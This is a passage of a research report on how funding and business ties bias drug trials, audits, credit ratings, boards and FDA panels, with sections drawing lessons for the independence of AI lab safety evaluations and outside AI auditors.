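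This study is limited as evidence about the effect of industry funding because it covered trials that companies had submitted to the FDA and had no comparison group with other funding. Turner and colleagues also could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

Research on psychotherapy suggests that commercial interest only partly explains biased reporting. Nobody holds a patent on psychotherapy, yet researchers never published 13 of 55 psychotherapy trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and the unpublished trials showed much smaller benefits than the published ones. De Vries and colleagues also looked at 142 psychotherapy papers, 49 of which an earlier analysis had classed as negative. Only 12 of those 49 papers said in their abstracts that the therapy was no better than the alternative. Researchers want to publish and may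 believe in their treatment, and both motives can produce the same pattern as a company's wish for sales.

Selective reporting is common across medicine. *Reporting bias in medical research* documents it for about 50 treatments in 40 conditions. Selective reporting of antidepressant trials has become less severe since public trial registration spread. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had openly reported 47% of the trials that were not positive, up from 11% for older antidepressants.

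The update also describes a subtler way to hide a failure. Two trials of desvenlafaxine (Pristiq) each failed and were published only in a single combined article. The article departed from the original plan for handling data from patients who dropped out, which made the combined result statistically significant. It reported that result in the abstract but did not mention the separate failures until the fifth page of the results section.

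### The same drugs under different sponsors

Sponsored trials may look better in the Cochrane figures partly because companies choose to fund better drugs. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, and no company wants to spend that on a drug it expects to fail. Oostrom found that companies fund more effective psychiatric drugs than governments and universities do, and that they also choose weaker comparators. A simple comparison of sponsored and other trials can't separate the effects of these choices from any bias in the results.

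Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth made the antidepressant Effexor, a rival to Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. All 17 trials were double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug.

The calculation is easiest to follow with paroxetine, sold as Paxil, in trials against a placebo. A patient counted as responding if their depression score fell by at least half. When paroxetine's maker was involved, an average of 47% of patients responded to the drug and 31% to the placebo. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%. The effect of sponsorship is the difference between the two gaps:

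(47 − 31) − (25 − 23) = 14 percentage points

Oostrom examined 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. When a drug's maker was involved in the trial, the drug's advantage over the placebo or the weakest drug in the trial was 0.17 standard deviations larger, which is about half the average advantage of 0.35. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to rank first in its trial.

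The effect was larger when industry funded all the trials of a pair of drugs and more than one company was involved. For these pairs, sponsorship raised a drug's advantage by 83%, compared with 39% for pairs with at least one trial without a sponsor. That makes sense if money is the cause, because rival companies want opposite results, while a university may have no stake in either drug.

Nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, so the estimate is causal only if trials comparing the same pair of treatments were otherwise equivalent. One possible difference is timing, since companies tend to run their trials earlier in a drug's life, when lucky results may be why the drug was approved. But the effect was still 0.14 after Oostrom adjusted for the time since approval, and 0.15 after excluding cases in which the only link to the company was an author's declared conflict of interest. The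 evidence is much stronger for antidepressants, since the effect for antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant.

Oostrom attributes most of the effect of sponsorship to selective publication, though the exact share depends on how many trials are missing. Adding each known unpublished trial once reduced the effect by 20%. If each stands for four trials, the reduction is about 50%. If companies and others ran four trials for every one in the whole sample, it is about 90%. The last assumption has some support, because Oostrom could find results for only 23% of a set of 163 registered antidepressant trials. All three figures are rough and depend on the assumption that the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones that researchers have found.

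Measured differences in trial design, such as dose, length and the patients' age and severity of illness, appeared to account for only about 4% of the effect. However, the uncertainty range extends to 45%, and the data did not cover everything a sponsor might influence, such as how closely staff monitored patients. For these drugs, then, the decision about what to publish probably contributed more to the effect than anything that happened during the trial.

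### Influential recent trials

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined the 600 most-cited trials published from 2019 onward. The conclusions favoured the sponsor's product in 279 (92.1%) of the 303 trials that only industry had funded, and in 80.1% of the 106 trials that combined industry money with other sources.

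Both groups had industry money, so the comparison does not cover trials without any. The percentages are also high partly because the researchers sampled the most-cited trials, which are likely to include few failures. Scientists cite successful trials more often than unsuccessful ones, about three times as often for antidepressants according to de Vries and colleagues. Siena and colleagues say that their results do not necessarily prove bias.

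In 37% of the trials that only industry had funded, the company's own analysts did all of the data analysis. Conclusions favoured the sponsor slightly more often when company analysts worked alone (92.7% against 87.4%), but a difference of that size could easily be chance. Trials funded only by industry were more likely than others to publish their full protocols, but only one of the 303 had made its data available to outsiders by the time of the study.

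### Studies that find no effect, or the reverse

Some reviews have found no link between funding and results. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* (Mugambi, Musekiwa and colleagues, 2013) examined 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics or similar ingredients and found no statistically significant association between who funded a trial and its overall conclusion.

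Conclusions were still positive more often in industry-funded trials (32 of 40, or 80%) than in trials with declared funding from elsewhere (7 of 11, or 64%). That is a risk ratio of about 1.26, not far below Cochrane's 1.34 for conclusions. With only 11 trials in the second group, the review could not have distinguished an effect of that size from chance, so it is weak evidence against sponsorship bias.

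Animal research on statins is a better counterexample. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in studies without industry funding. One possible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials wants to know early if a drug will fail. Although the industry-funded studies found smaller benefits, their written conclusions were more often positive (18 of 19 studies, compared with 21 of 28 without industry funding), a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

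Reviews of artificially sweetened drinks also test the objection that companies simply back better products, because the product is the same whoever pays. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, compared 31 reviews of how these drinks affect weight. All four reviews funded by the sweetener industry reached favourable conclusions, and all four funded by competitors, such as the sugar industry, reached unfavourable ones. Of the other 23, 15 were favourable. Better products cannot explain why the conclusions varied with the funder, though the numbers are tiny and Mandrioli and colleagues counted "inconclusive" as favourable.

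### What would have to hold for AI

Most of the medical evidence concerns benefits, whereas a safety evaluation looks for harm. Laboratory research on whether drugs that treat anaemia in cancer patients might also help tumours grow is closer to the AI case. These drugs imitate the hormone erythropoietin. According to Fugh-Berman, 32 of 34 studies by researchers without industry funding found that the hormone set off signals inside cells that could promote cancer. None of the ten researchers funded or employed by the manufacturers reported such signals. Nobody matched these studies as closely as Oostrom matched drug trials, so differences in method may explain some of the contrast.

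An AI lab usually tests its own product, so the nearest medical equivalent is a drug company's own trial rather than a company grant to a university. This makes the medical findings more relevant to labs' evaluations in general, but less relevant to the influence of commercial partners. Lundh, Oostrom and their colleagues measured what happens when a product's maker has a stake in the result, but did not test whether a drug company's investors or suppliers changed its findings. Applying the evidence to Amazon or Microsoft requires assuming that a partner's interest influences the people who run the evaluations, or that it strengthens the lab's own wish to sell.

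The lab would also have to benefit from a reassuring result. It often does, since an alarming finding can delay a release or require expensive safeguards. But a lab has reasons to want the truth, as the statin companies may have had with their animal studies. A missed danger could lead to an accident, and the lab's engineers need accurate results to fix a model.

Evaluators would also need discretion, and they have plenty. For example, they can give a model too little time or too few tools in a test of dangerous abilities. This is like giving a rival drug at too low a dose, because a weak result is then poor evidence of what the model or drug can do. Sponsorship made a large difference even in antidepressant trials, which are fairly standardised, with common rating scales and double-blind designs. AI evaluations have fewer settled conventions, which probably leaves more room for bias.

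If selective publication is the main cause of bias in medicine, the most important condition for similar bias in AI is a lab's ability to run a test and leave out the result. To check whether a lab had done this, an outsider would need a complete list of its tests, like the list of trials Turner and colleagues found in the FDA's files. To measure the bias directly, researchers would have to adapt Oostrom's method and compare the lab's results with those of people who have no stake in the model, using the same model and the same tests. Capability benchmarks, which both labs and outsiders run, come closest to allowing that comparison.

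## How auditors and rating agencies treat the clients that pay them

Most of the medical evidence concerns companies that test their own products. Auditors and credit rating agencies are separate from the companies they examine, but those companies usually choose and pay them. AI labs use the same arrangement, known as "auditee pays", when they hire outside evaluators to test their models.

US law requires companies with publicly traded shares to pay an outside auditor to check their accounts. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, from AAA down to D for a borrower that has already defaulted. The agencies originally charged the investors who used the ratings, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issue the bonds. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) links the change to cheap photocopying, which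 made it hard to stop subscribers from sharing ratings.

### Keeping the client or protecting a reputation

An examiner that depends on a client's fees has a reason to be lenient. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) states that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. But clients also pay for credibility. Investors would learn to ignore an auditor that approved everything, and its reports would be worth little to any client. An examiner that does one client a favour therefore risks losing income from its other clients.

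DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality* and a related paper from the same year, argued that this risk makes large audit firms more independent than small ones. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, set out the reasoning. A new client costs more to audit at first because the auditor has to learn the business. Firms bid below cost in the first year to win the client, then recover the loss through later fees. For example, a firm might charge $600,000 for a first audit that costs it $1 million, then $800,000 a year for audits that cost $700,000. It needs to keep the client for four more years to break even, which gives the client leverage.

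A firm with many clients earns this kind of later profit from each of them, and could lose much of it if a lax audit became public. These profits act as a "collateral bond" against cheating. Suppose a firm has *n* equally profitable clients, and one will leave unless the firm approves misleading accounts. Let *p* be the probability that the public finds out, and *s* the share of the other clients that would then leave. Ignoring fines and lawsuits, leniency pays if:

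p × s × (n − 1) < 1

If leniency toward one client has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would drive away every other client, a firm with 10 clients expects to lose 0.45 clients to keep one, so it does better to be lenient. A firm with 100 clients expects to lose about five, so it does better to refuse. But if exposure would drive away only a tenth of the other clients, the larger firm expects to lose about half a client and also does better to be lenient. Having more clients therefore protects a firm's independence only if exposure is likely enough and enough clients would leave.

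Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown auditors' costs fall much as they get to know a client. The research on firm size that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues review is inconclusive. They point out that a large firm may not need any one client, but an individual partner's career can depend heavily on one account. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's largest audit firms when it audited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Andersen had an internal group to uphold professional standards, but the firm's top leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

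### What happened when Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) continued to charge investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to examine the effect of the payment model, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's when it charged investors. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose to the same level as Moody's.

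The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this reduced a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

Using Moody's as a benchmark rules out a general improvement in bond quality, but not some other change at S&P in 1974. Issuers that paid may also have given S&P private information that justified better ratings. But private information would not easily explain why ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greatest, so the payment model is the more likely cause.

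Rating agencies may also treat large clients better. He, Qian and Strahan (2012) studied mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds backed by pools of home loans. In the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields on securities from large issuers than on similar ones from small issuers. The large issuers' securities later lost more value. These results suggest that agencies were more generous to the issuers that brought them the most business, and that investors partly suspected it.

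In *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, Mählmann (2011) found that companies with longer ties to a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. Investors also paid less for these companies' bonds than would be expected from the ratings. The agency need not have been lenient on purpose, since a long-standing client may have learned which information impresses it.

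The influence can come from an agency's owners as well as its clients. In *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) studied Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, which together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's rated companies in which these two shareholders had important investments more favourably than S&P did, especially when the investments were large and long-lasting. Its ratings of those companies were not more informative. This case resembles an AI lab whose investor has other business interests more closely than the fee studies do, although the pattern does not show whether either shareholder asked for favourable treatment.

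### More competition between rating agencies

Regulators have often hoped that competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, a third agency. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its growth varied between industries, which let them compare how Moody's and S&P behaved where Fitch was a stronger or weaker rival.

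Where Fitch had a larger market share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond yields less closely. S&P's ratings also predicted default less accurately. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P considered risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it considered safe, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

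Becker and Milbourn think that competition weakened rating agencies' incentive to protect their reputations. An agency accepts the short-term cost of upsetting a client because a good reputation will bring profits later. If a rival will take some of those profits anyway, the reputation is worth less.

Other researchers dispute this finding. Becker and Milbourn adjusted for fixed differences between industries and for overall trends. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used a different method to account for unobserved features of each industry and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Covitz and Harrison had earlier used data from 1997 to 2002 and found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P. In insurance, ratings appear to have become more informative after a second rating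 agency entered the market. The evidence does not support the claim that more examiners generally make examinations worse, but it gives little reason to rely on competition as a safeguard.

### Experiments on unconscious bias

DeAngelo treats leniency as a choice auditors make after weighing the gains and losses. But auditors who sincerely come to see a client's accounts as acceptable may never make that calculation. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested this possibility in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), using 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest firms. Each auditor read five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that an outside investor had.

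Auditors in the first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% in the second, a statistically significant difference even though no money was at stake and no client would ever see the answers. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form mentioned "Auditor independence and bias". However, when they had to give their own valuations, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

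In a second experiment, 56 members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. They then gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value, and earned extra money if it was close to the $14 million estimate of a panel of experts. Sellers' advisers still put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The researchers also asked the advisers how far their roles had shifted their estimates, and their answers accounted for only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

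Some advisers received a fixed fee, some a share of the client's gains, and some the prospect of future business from the client. How they were paid had no significant effect on the private estimates, so a fixed fee may not be enough to make an examiner impartial. But each combination of role and payment had only about nine advisers, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also lasted a single session, whereas a real auditor may depend on a client for years.

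Over that time, small concessions can build on one another. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues describe an auditor who accepts a borderline accounting practice one year. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would cast doubt on the auditor's earlier approval. By the third year the auditor accepts a clear violation to avoid admitting the previous mistakes, and by the fourth the auditor and client are hiding it together. This is a hypothesis about how scandals such as Enron develop, and the experiments did not test it.

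### Evidence that auditors resist pressure

*Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000), which an academic journal published the following year, found that auditors were less lenient with their more important clients, the opposite of what we would expect if fees made auditors lenient. The study covered 6,747 US companies audited by the five largest audit firms in the 1996 financial year. No client accounted for more than 0.2% of the sales its audit firm audited nationally, but the average client accounted for about 8% of the sales audited by its local office. Local offices also negotiate with clients and issue the reports, so dependence on one client should matter at that level.

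Reynolds and Francis first looked at going-concern warnings, in which an auditor states substantial doubt that a company will survive the next year. Of 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, 224 received one. Clients that made up a larger share of the audit office's business were slightly more likely to get a warning. An increase of ten percentage points in that share raised the estimated odds by about 13%, though the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

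Reynolds and Francis then looked at accruals, the accounting adjustments that separate reported profit from cash. Accruals rely on estimates, so managers can use them to make profits look better or smoother. Important clients had smaller unexplained accruals. The same ten-point increase went with a reduction of about 4% of the average, and this result was statistically much stronger. They concluded that auditors were stricter with large clients because a failure there would bring more lawsuits and do more damage to the audit firm's reputation.

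One weakness is how the study measures a client's importance. The researchers had no data on fees, so they took the logarithm of each client's sales and divided it by the sum of the logarithms for all the office's clients. On that scale, a client with $10 billion in sales counts only 1.4 times as much as one with $100 million. The measure therefore depends mostly on how many clients an office has, and the results may partly reflect stricter auditing in small offices. The results still held when the researchers excluded the smallest and largest offices.

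Francis himself held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five firms, and sent the paper to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, when the agency was considering banning auditors from consulting for their audit clients. That is a reason to check the work carefully, but other researchers have reached similar conclusions about fees.

Consulting had become a major business for audit firms, and critics feared that auditors would go easy on clients to keep that business. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between going-concern warnings and consulting fees, audit fees or total fees. *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* looked at 203 companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013, and also found no significant link. This is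 a useful check because a warning would have been right for all of those companies. But by then the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had restricted consulting for audit clients. Some research using other measures of audit quality suggests that high consulting fees do bias auditors.

These findings are compatible with the experiments. Reynolds and Francis compared important clients with less important ones, and assumed that auditors judged the latter objectively. If auditors favour all paying clients to a similar degree, comparing clients will not detect it. The experiment with auditors did detect this bias, because half the participants imagined working for somebody else. On the narrower question of whether large fees bought extra leniency on going-concern warnings, the evidence from real audits is better, and suggests that they usually did not.

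### What makes leniency costly, and how AI compares

The results vary partly because leniency is riskier for some examiners than for others, depending largely on whether their mistakes come to light. A going-concern warning covers one year, so when a company collapses without a warning, the auditor's mistake is soon obvious. By contrast, agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or even twenty years before the borrower has to repay in full.

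Some mistakes in AI evaluations are discovered sooner than others. If an evaluator approves weak safeguards on a public model, users may break them within days. If it wrongly concludes that a model could not help someone make a biological weapon, the mistake may go unnoticed until an attack. Mistakes about a model that a lab uses only internally would be harder still for outsiders to discover.

Liability gives auditors another reason to be strict. Reynolds and Francis calculated that the damages claimed in a lawsuit over a 10% fall in General Motors' market value would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any of the five largest audit firms. Auditors could once owe the full damages if other defendants could not pay, but in 1995 Congress limited most auditors' liability to their share of the blame. The strictness Reynolds and Francis found in 1996 audits suggests that the remaining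 threat of lawsuits, together with concern for reputation, was still enough to keep auditors strict.

The legal position of AI evaluators is less settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith, but warns against leaving nobody liable. A small non-profit evaluator could not pay for a catastrophe even if it were liable, so the threat of damages would influence it less than it would a large audit firm.

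There are only a few AI labs, so an evaluator that depends on their fees cannot build up the large collateral bond in DeAngelo's argument. With five equally valuable clients, leniency is profitable under the formula above unless the probability of exposure exceeds 25%, even if all four other labs would leave after exposure. They might stay, since a lab that wants a quick approval could prefer a lenient evaluator. Income from governments or foundations would make an evaluator less dependent on any lab.

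Finally, an examiner risks less by being strict if the client cannot easily avoid its judgment. Moody's and S&P rate almost all publicly issued US corporate bonds, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer gains little by refusing to hire them. Issuers of mortgage-backed securities had more power because the agencies could not rate their products without private information from the issuer. A listed company must have an auditor. It can change firms, but Reynolds and Francis cite research in which companies that switched after a going-concern warning did not get a better report from the new one.

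AI labs are in a similar position to the mortgage issuers. Anyone can test a public model, but an evaluator needs the lab's permission to examine an unreleased one or see internal records. Brundage and colleagues found that labs usually grant this access through individually negotiated contracts and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. They propose standard terms that would stop labs from shopping for a favourable auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

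Changing who pays for a rating would help only if the new payer wanted an accurate one. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulators require some investors to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so those investors also benefit from generous ratings. An AI evaluator paid by a lab's investors or cloud suppliers could face similar pressure, because both profit when the lab's models sell.

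## How business ties influence boards, expert panels and product decisions

Even when an evaluation or audit is honest, directors, expert committees and managers still have to decide how to act on it, and some of them have business ties of their own. Many of their decisions are well documented, because listed companies disclose who sits on their boards and government panels record how each member votes.

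### Bankers on company boards

A banker who joins a company's board has a duty to the company's shareholders but still works for the bank. In *Financial Expertise of Directors*, Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2007) studied 282 large US companies from 1988 to 2001.

Companies with a commercial banker on the board took out larger loans, by about $347 million on average after adjusting for company size, credit rating and other features. The extra money went mainly to companies that could already raise money easily. When the director's own bank was one of the lenders, loans were about $911 million larger at these companies but only $213 million larger at companies that were short of finance, a marginally significant difference (p = 0.09).

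The companies that could raise money easily and borrowed from a director's bank had worse prospects than others in their industries, judging by their market value. Their return on assets also fell by about 1.7 percentage points relative to their industries between the year before the loan and the year after. The extra lending did not make default more likely, so the banks gained large, fairly safe loans, while shareholders gained nothing that the researchers could detect.

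A company might invite a banker onto its board because it already plans to borrow. To rule this out, Güner and colleagues used the banking crisis of the late 1970s and 1980s. Many banks failed, so companies that filled board seats between 1976 and 1985 had fewer bankers to choose from. Because directors often stay for years, some boards were short of bankers in the 1990s for reasons unrelated to their borrowing plans at the time. Companies with more bankers still relied less on their own cash to pay for investment, although the result was only marginally significant. The test supports a causal effect on investment, but the evidence on who gained is weaker because it comes from ordinary comparisons.

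Investment bankers have a different interest, because their banks earn fees from takeovers and bond sales. In the five days around a takeover bid, the buyer's shares lost 1.33% relative to the market if it had an investment banker on its board and 0.32% if it did not, though that gap could be chance. The gap was about twice as large, and statistically significant, when the target was a private company, whose value is harder for other directors and shareholders to check.

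The figures for bond sales come closer to separating the effects of directors' expertise from those of self-interest. Companies with an investment banker on the board paid underwriting fees about 11% below the average, but only when the director's own bank was not handling the sale. Bankers on the board had almost no detectable influence on executive pay, where their banks had little at stake.

A later study also suggests that the harm comes from the conflict of interest rather than the banking background. Carrier Management (2014) reported on research covering nearly 2,500 acquisitions between 1999 and 2008, which examined directors with investment banking experience but no conflict of interest. Companies with such directors had returns 0.8% higher when they announced a deal, worth about $36 million to shareholders. The comparison between the two studies is rough because they cover different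 years and companies, and because Güner and colleagues counted every serving investment banker, whether or not the director's bank worked on the takeover.

### Useful connections and formal independence

Directors from a company's supplier or customer industries can give its board information that is otherwise hard to get, such as whether demand is about to fall. In *Do Directors from Related Industries Help Bridge the Information Gap?*, Dass, Kini and colleagues (2014) found that these directors increased company value and performance, especially at companies with severe information problems. Share prices also tended to rise when companies announced such appointments.

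A director from a related industry does not necessarily work for one of the company's own suppliers or customers. Dass and colleagues recognise that the company has reason to worry about conflicts of interest when a director does, and that such a director might leak its secrets to rivals. Minnick and Raman (2014) cite research showing that buyers sit on their suppliers' boards more often when they also own part of the supplier.

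All these studies measure how directors affect the company or its shareholders. Those effects are a poor guide to safety, because a director who helps sell a risky product faster may raise the company's value while increasing the danger to everyone else.

Rules on board independence usually cover financial and family ties but not friendship. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, tried to measure the social ties these rules miss. They checked whether directors and chief executives shared a university, military service, home region, academic field or industry, and generally required at least two matches to count a director as socially tied. In their sample of large US companies, 87% of boards were independent under the usual definition, but only 62% were independent when social ties also counted.

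*Three Essays on Corporate Boards* (Kim, 2009), a dissertation that includes a version of the study, gives the example of the health-care company Cardinal Health. In 2000, ten of its 13 directors were formally independent of the chief executive, but only five of those ten also had no social ties to the chief executive. One of the ten came from the chief executive's home town, had attended the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job.

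Chief executives were paid about $3.3 million a year less when most directors had neither formal nor social ties to them. Average pay was $12.8 million. Formal independence alone made no significant difference. Two people from the same region with the same degree are not necessarily friends, so the measure of social ties is imperfect. The pay difference might also arise because complex companies need both a highly paid chief executive and a friendly board. But the extra pay associated with socially tied boards also predicted worse company performance later, which the need for a talented executive would not explain.

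Another of Kim's essays is about who assigns directors to board committees. At companies where the chief executive helped make these assignments, people with financial or family ties made up 21% of audit committee members, compared with 8% at other companies. New rules in 2002 and 2003 took chief executives out of the process, and directors with such ties then became less common even on committees whose membership the rules did not restrict. However, some companies responded by replacing these directors on audit committees with people who had social ties to the chief executive, and those companies then adjusted their reported profits more than others did.

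### Votes on drug advisory committees

The FDA relies on more than 30 committees of outside experts, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). It does not have to follow their votes, but *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that 88% of its actions between 2010 and 2021 matched them.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011, comparing members who had declared financial ties with those who had none. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means that ties made no difference to the odds of voting for the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review). The ranges below are rough calculations from the published p-values.

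| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | p-value | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to the sponsor | 1.49 | 0.03 | 1.04 to 2.1 |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| On an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 1.6 to 15 |

The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) gives the results as probabilities. Members overall had a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor, compared with 63% for those with ties only to the sponsor and 84% for those who served only on the sponsor's advisory boards. The 84% figure can be checked by multiplying the overall odds, about 1.08 to 1, by 4.97, which gives about 5.4 to 1.

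Sponsors may invite experts who already think well of their drugs onto their advisory boards, so these members might have voted the same way without being paid. The range is wide, so the size of that effect is also very uncertain.

The evidence that ties to several companies are harmless is weaker than it first appears, because the ranges for the first two groups overlap and chance alone could easily produce a difference as large as the one between 1.49 and 1.16. But another result suggests that competing interests can offset each other. Members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members with no ties, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014).

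Exclusive ties might matter more for at least two plausible reasons. An expert paid by rival companies has interests on both sides, because approving one client's drug may reduce another client's sales. An expert with several clients can also afford to lose one.

These explanations have different implications for AI labs. If opposing interests protect judgment, a lab gains little from adding partners that all profit when its models sell. If judgment depends instead on being able to withstand the loss of a client, having several partners should help even when they want the same thing. An outside evaluator that works for several rival labs would have both protections, though the labs might all prefer a lenient evaluator. The voting data cannot show which explanation is right.

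Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reports that James Cooper and a co-author reached a more reassuring conclusion about FDA advisory committees as a whole. Committees with conflicts of interest voted for approval 70.0% of the time, compared with 69.1% for those without. When the conflicts favoured the drug, the rate rose to 80%, but the FDA approved 90% of those drugs, so they may simply have been better. However, the FDA's approval is not a fully independent check, because the agency sees the committee's vote before deciding.

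Only 42% of the approval votes that surprised stock market investors came from committees with conflicts of interest, although those committees made up most of the sample. But investors can allow for a known bias, so an approval from a committee that usually favours the sponsor will not surprise them.

Both studies could be right, because few members had conflicts (the median share at a meeting was about 13%). If those members were 11 percentage points more likely to vote for the sponsor, the sponsor's expected share of the committee's votes would rise by only about 1.4 points, which would rarely change the outcome. One person's bias would have much more influence on a decision made by one or two executives.

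### Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines

Boeing's 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that airlines already flew. In 2011 Boeing agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by $1 million if pilots needed additional training, according to Courthouse News. CBS News, citing a congressional investigation, reported that simulator training would have cost Boeing up to $400 million under that contract.

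The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's 2020 *Final Committee Report* describes "Level B" training, which pilots could complete without a simulator, as a design objective for Boeing's 737 MAX. It also covers how Boeing promoted the aircraft and pressured airlines over training.

The MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. In October 2018 and March 2019, two MAX aircraft crashed after faulty sensor readings activated the software, killing 346 people. Boeing reversed its position on simulator training after the crashes.

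During development, Boeing tried to avoid disclosing MCAS as a new function, according to CBS News. Calling it new could have led to closer scrutiny and a requirement for simulator training. Boeing's decision about what to tell regulators therefore also affected how much it earned from its customers.

Boeing employees had raised concerns about the software itself. In 2016 an engineer who watched a pilot struggle in a simulator asked about repeated MCAS activations. Another employee questioned why MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The investigators found that Boeing dismissed such questions or did not look into them thoroughly. The training discount explains this response less well than it explains the disclosure decision, because these concerns were about the software's design.

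The evidence for a commercial motive is still unusually good. The contract put a price on the training decision, and the committee's investigators linked Boeing's description of MCAS to its wish to avoid simulator training. The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so readers might want to check its interpretation against the underlying records. The price clause, however, does not depend on that interpretation.

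The claim that the Southwest contract in particular caused Boeing to describe MCAS as it did is an inference. Boeing had other reasons to minimize training. It was selling the MAX to many airlines, competing with the Airbus A320neo and facing pressure from Wall Street to deliver profits. It may also have agreed to the discount because it already expected to avoid simulator training. In that case, the clause was partly a result of Boeing's strategy, though it would still have made changing that strategy more expensive.

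The clause could have this effect without Southwest asking Boeing to conceal anything. Airlines have an ordinary commercial reason to want cheap training, but the contract made a regulator's safety decision costly for Boeing years before employees raised their questions about MCAS in 2016.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

A commercial agreement can also affect safety by leaving less time to make a decision. In 1992 drug companies began paying fees to the FDA, which agreed to speed up its reviews. The FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Critics worried that the arrangement would make the agency too dependent on drug companies for money, according to Harvard Magazine's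 *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, worked with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn to test whether the deadlines had affected drug safety. Their 2008 study found that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. These problems included withdrawals and new warnings about serious risks. The painkiller Vioxx was approved near a deadline, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

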